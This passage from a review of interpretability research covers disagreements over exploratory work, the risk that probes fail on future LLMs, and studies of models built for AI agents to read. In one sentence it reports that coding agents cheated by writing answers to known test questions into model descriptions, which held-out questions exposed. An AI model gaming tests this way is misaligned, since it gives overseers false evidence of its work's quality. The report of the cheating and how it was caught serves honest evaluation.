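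Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work is valuable, and some of their own examples support Bau. One is a 2021 study that proposed a way of thinking about how LLMs store information. It recommended no action, but it helped inspire later methods for editing what a model has learned. The study might have fared poorly if judged strictly on its immediate usefulness.

The DeepMind team also supports some curiosity-driven work. It suggests that researchers explore freely for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then show that what they learned helps with some task, even one chosen afterwards. The team thinks interpretability researchers already do too much curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, but it wants some of the field to continue with ambitious projects. So the two sides disagree mainly about how much of each kind of work the field needs, and none of the evidence here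 can settle that.

Gao's worry about future systems is harder to answer. A linear probe that recognises harmful requests today might fail on an LLM that represents them differently, and the probe's users would not know why. Nanda and colleagues reply that the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble current LLMs. They also doubt that studying very small models is a safer choice, since many findings may not apply to large ones. The bracket mistake found in sparse models also appeared in dense ones, but those dense models were no more capable. Testing under changed conditions, as Smith and colleagues did, gives some protection, but researchers can test only the changes they think of.

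### When the reader is an AI

Another proposal, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, responds to both Nanda and Gao by suggesting that researchers train AI assistants to understand LLMs for them. For example, an assistant could learn to predict an LLM's behaviour from its activations. It would first have to compress the activations into a short list of concepts, so that people could inspect its answers. The assistant might come to understand the LLM far better than any person, and people would ask it questions. On this view, sparse features are valuable because people can inspect them, whether or not they are the concepts the network uses.

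In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) designed models for AI agents to read. They had coding agents invent types of model for tables of data, and scored each one on accuracy and on how easily an LLM could use it. For the second score, an LLM saw only a printed description of the trained model and answered questions about it, such as what it would predict for a given input or which input would produce a given output. This tests Lipton's simulatability with an LLM in place of a person.

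Existing models showed a clear trade-off between predicting accurately and passing the tests. The most accurate one passed 17% of the tests, while ordinary linear regression passed 69% but predicted much less well. One of the new models passed 71% and was nearly as accurate as the best existing model. Singh and colleagues then gave some of the new models to four AI agents that analyse data. The agents' scores on 13 research questions rose by between 8% and 73%, with the largest gains for the weaker agents. An LLM scored the agents' work against analyses by human experts. On mortgage data, the printed weights helped agents notice that gender had a small effect, something the bank's auditor would want to know.

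A model's size also mattered when the reader was an LLM. Most of the successful models had strict limits on the length of their descriptions, and models whose descriptions grew with the data did badly on the tests. This gives the complexity view some support, since LLMs evidently have trouble with long models, as people do.

But a short description may not match the model. Eight of the ten models that Singh and colleagues examined closely used a separate method to generate the printed description. Some printed a single slope for a feature but predicted with a more complicated curve. Such a description is close to a post-hoc explanation, and Rudin's warning about simplified copies applies to it. Some of the coding agents also cheated by writing the answers to known test questions into the description. The researchers caught this with 157 further questions that the agents had not seen.

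AI agents fit easily into the task view as another audience. A model that suits an agent might not suit a person, and Singh and colleagues did not test whether people find the new models easier to read. But the agent is usually not the final audience. If the bank's auditor asks an agent, itself a black box, whether a model depends on gender, the answer could be wrong because the agent misread the description or because the description did not match the model.

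The auditor needs checks that don't require trusting the agent. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim let an LLM write their rules but tested each rule by changing the network. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* similarly suggests asking assistants for claims that people can test. The auditor could ask the agent for two applicants who differ only in gender but receive different scores, then run both through the bank's model to check the scores.
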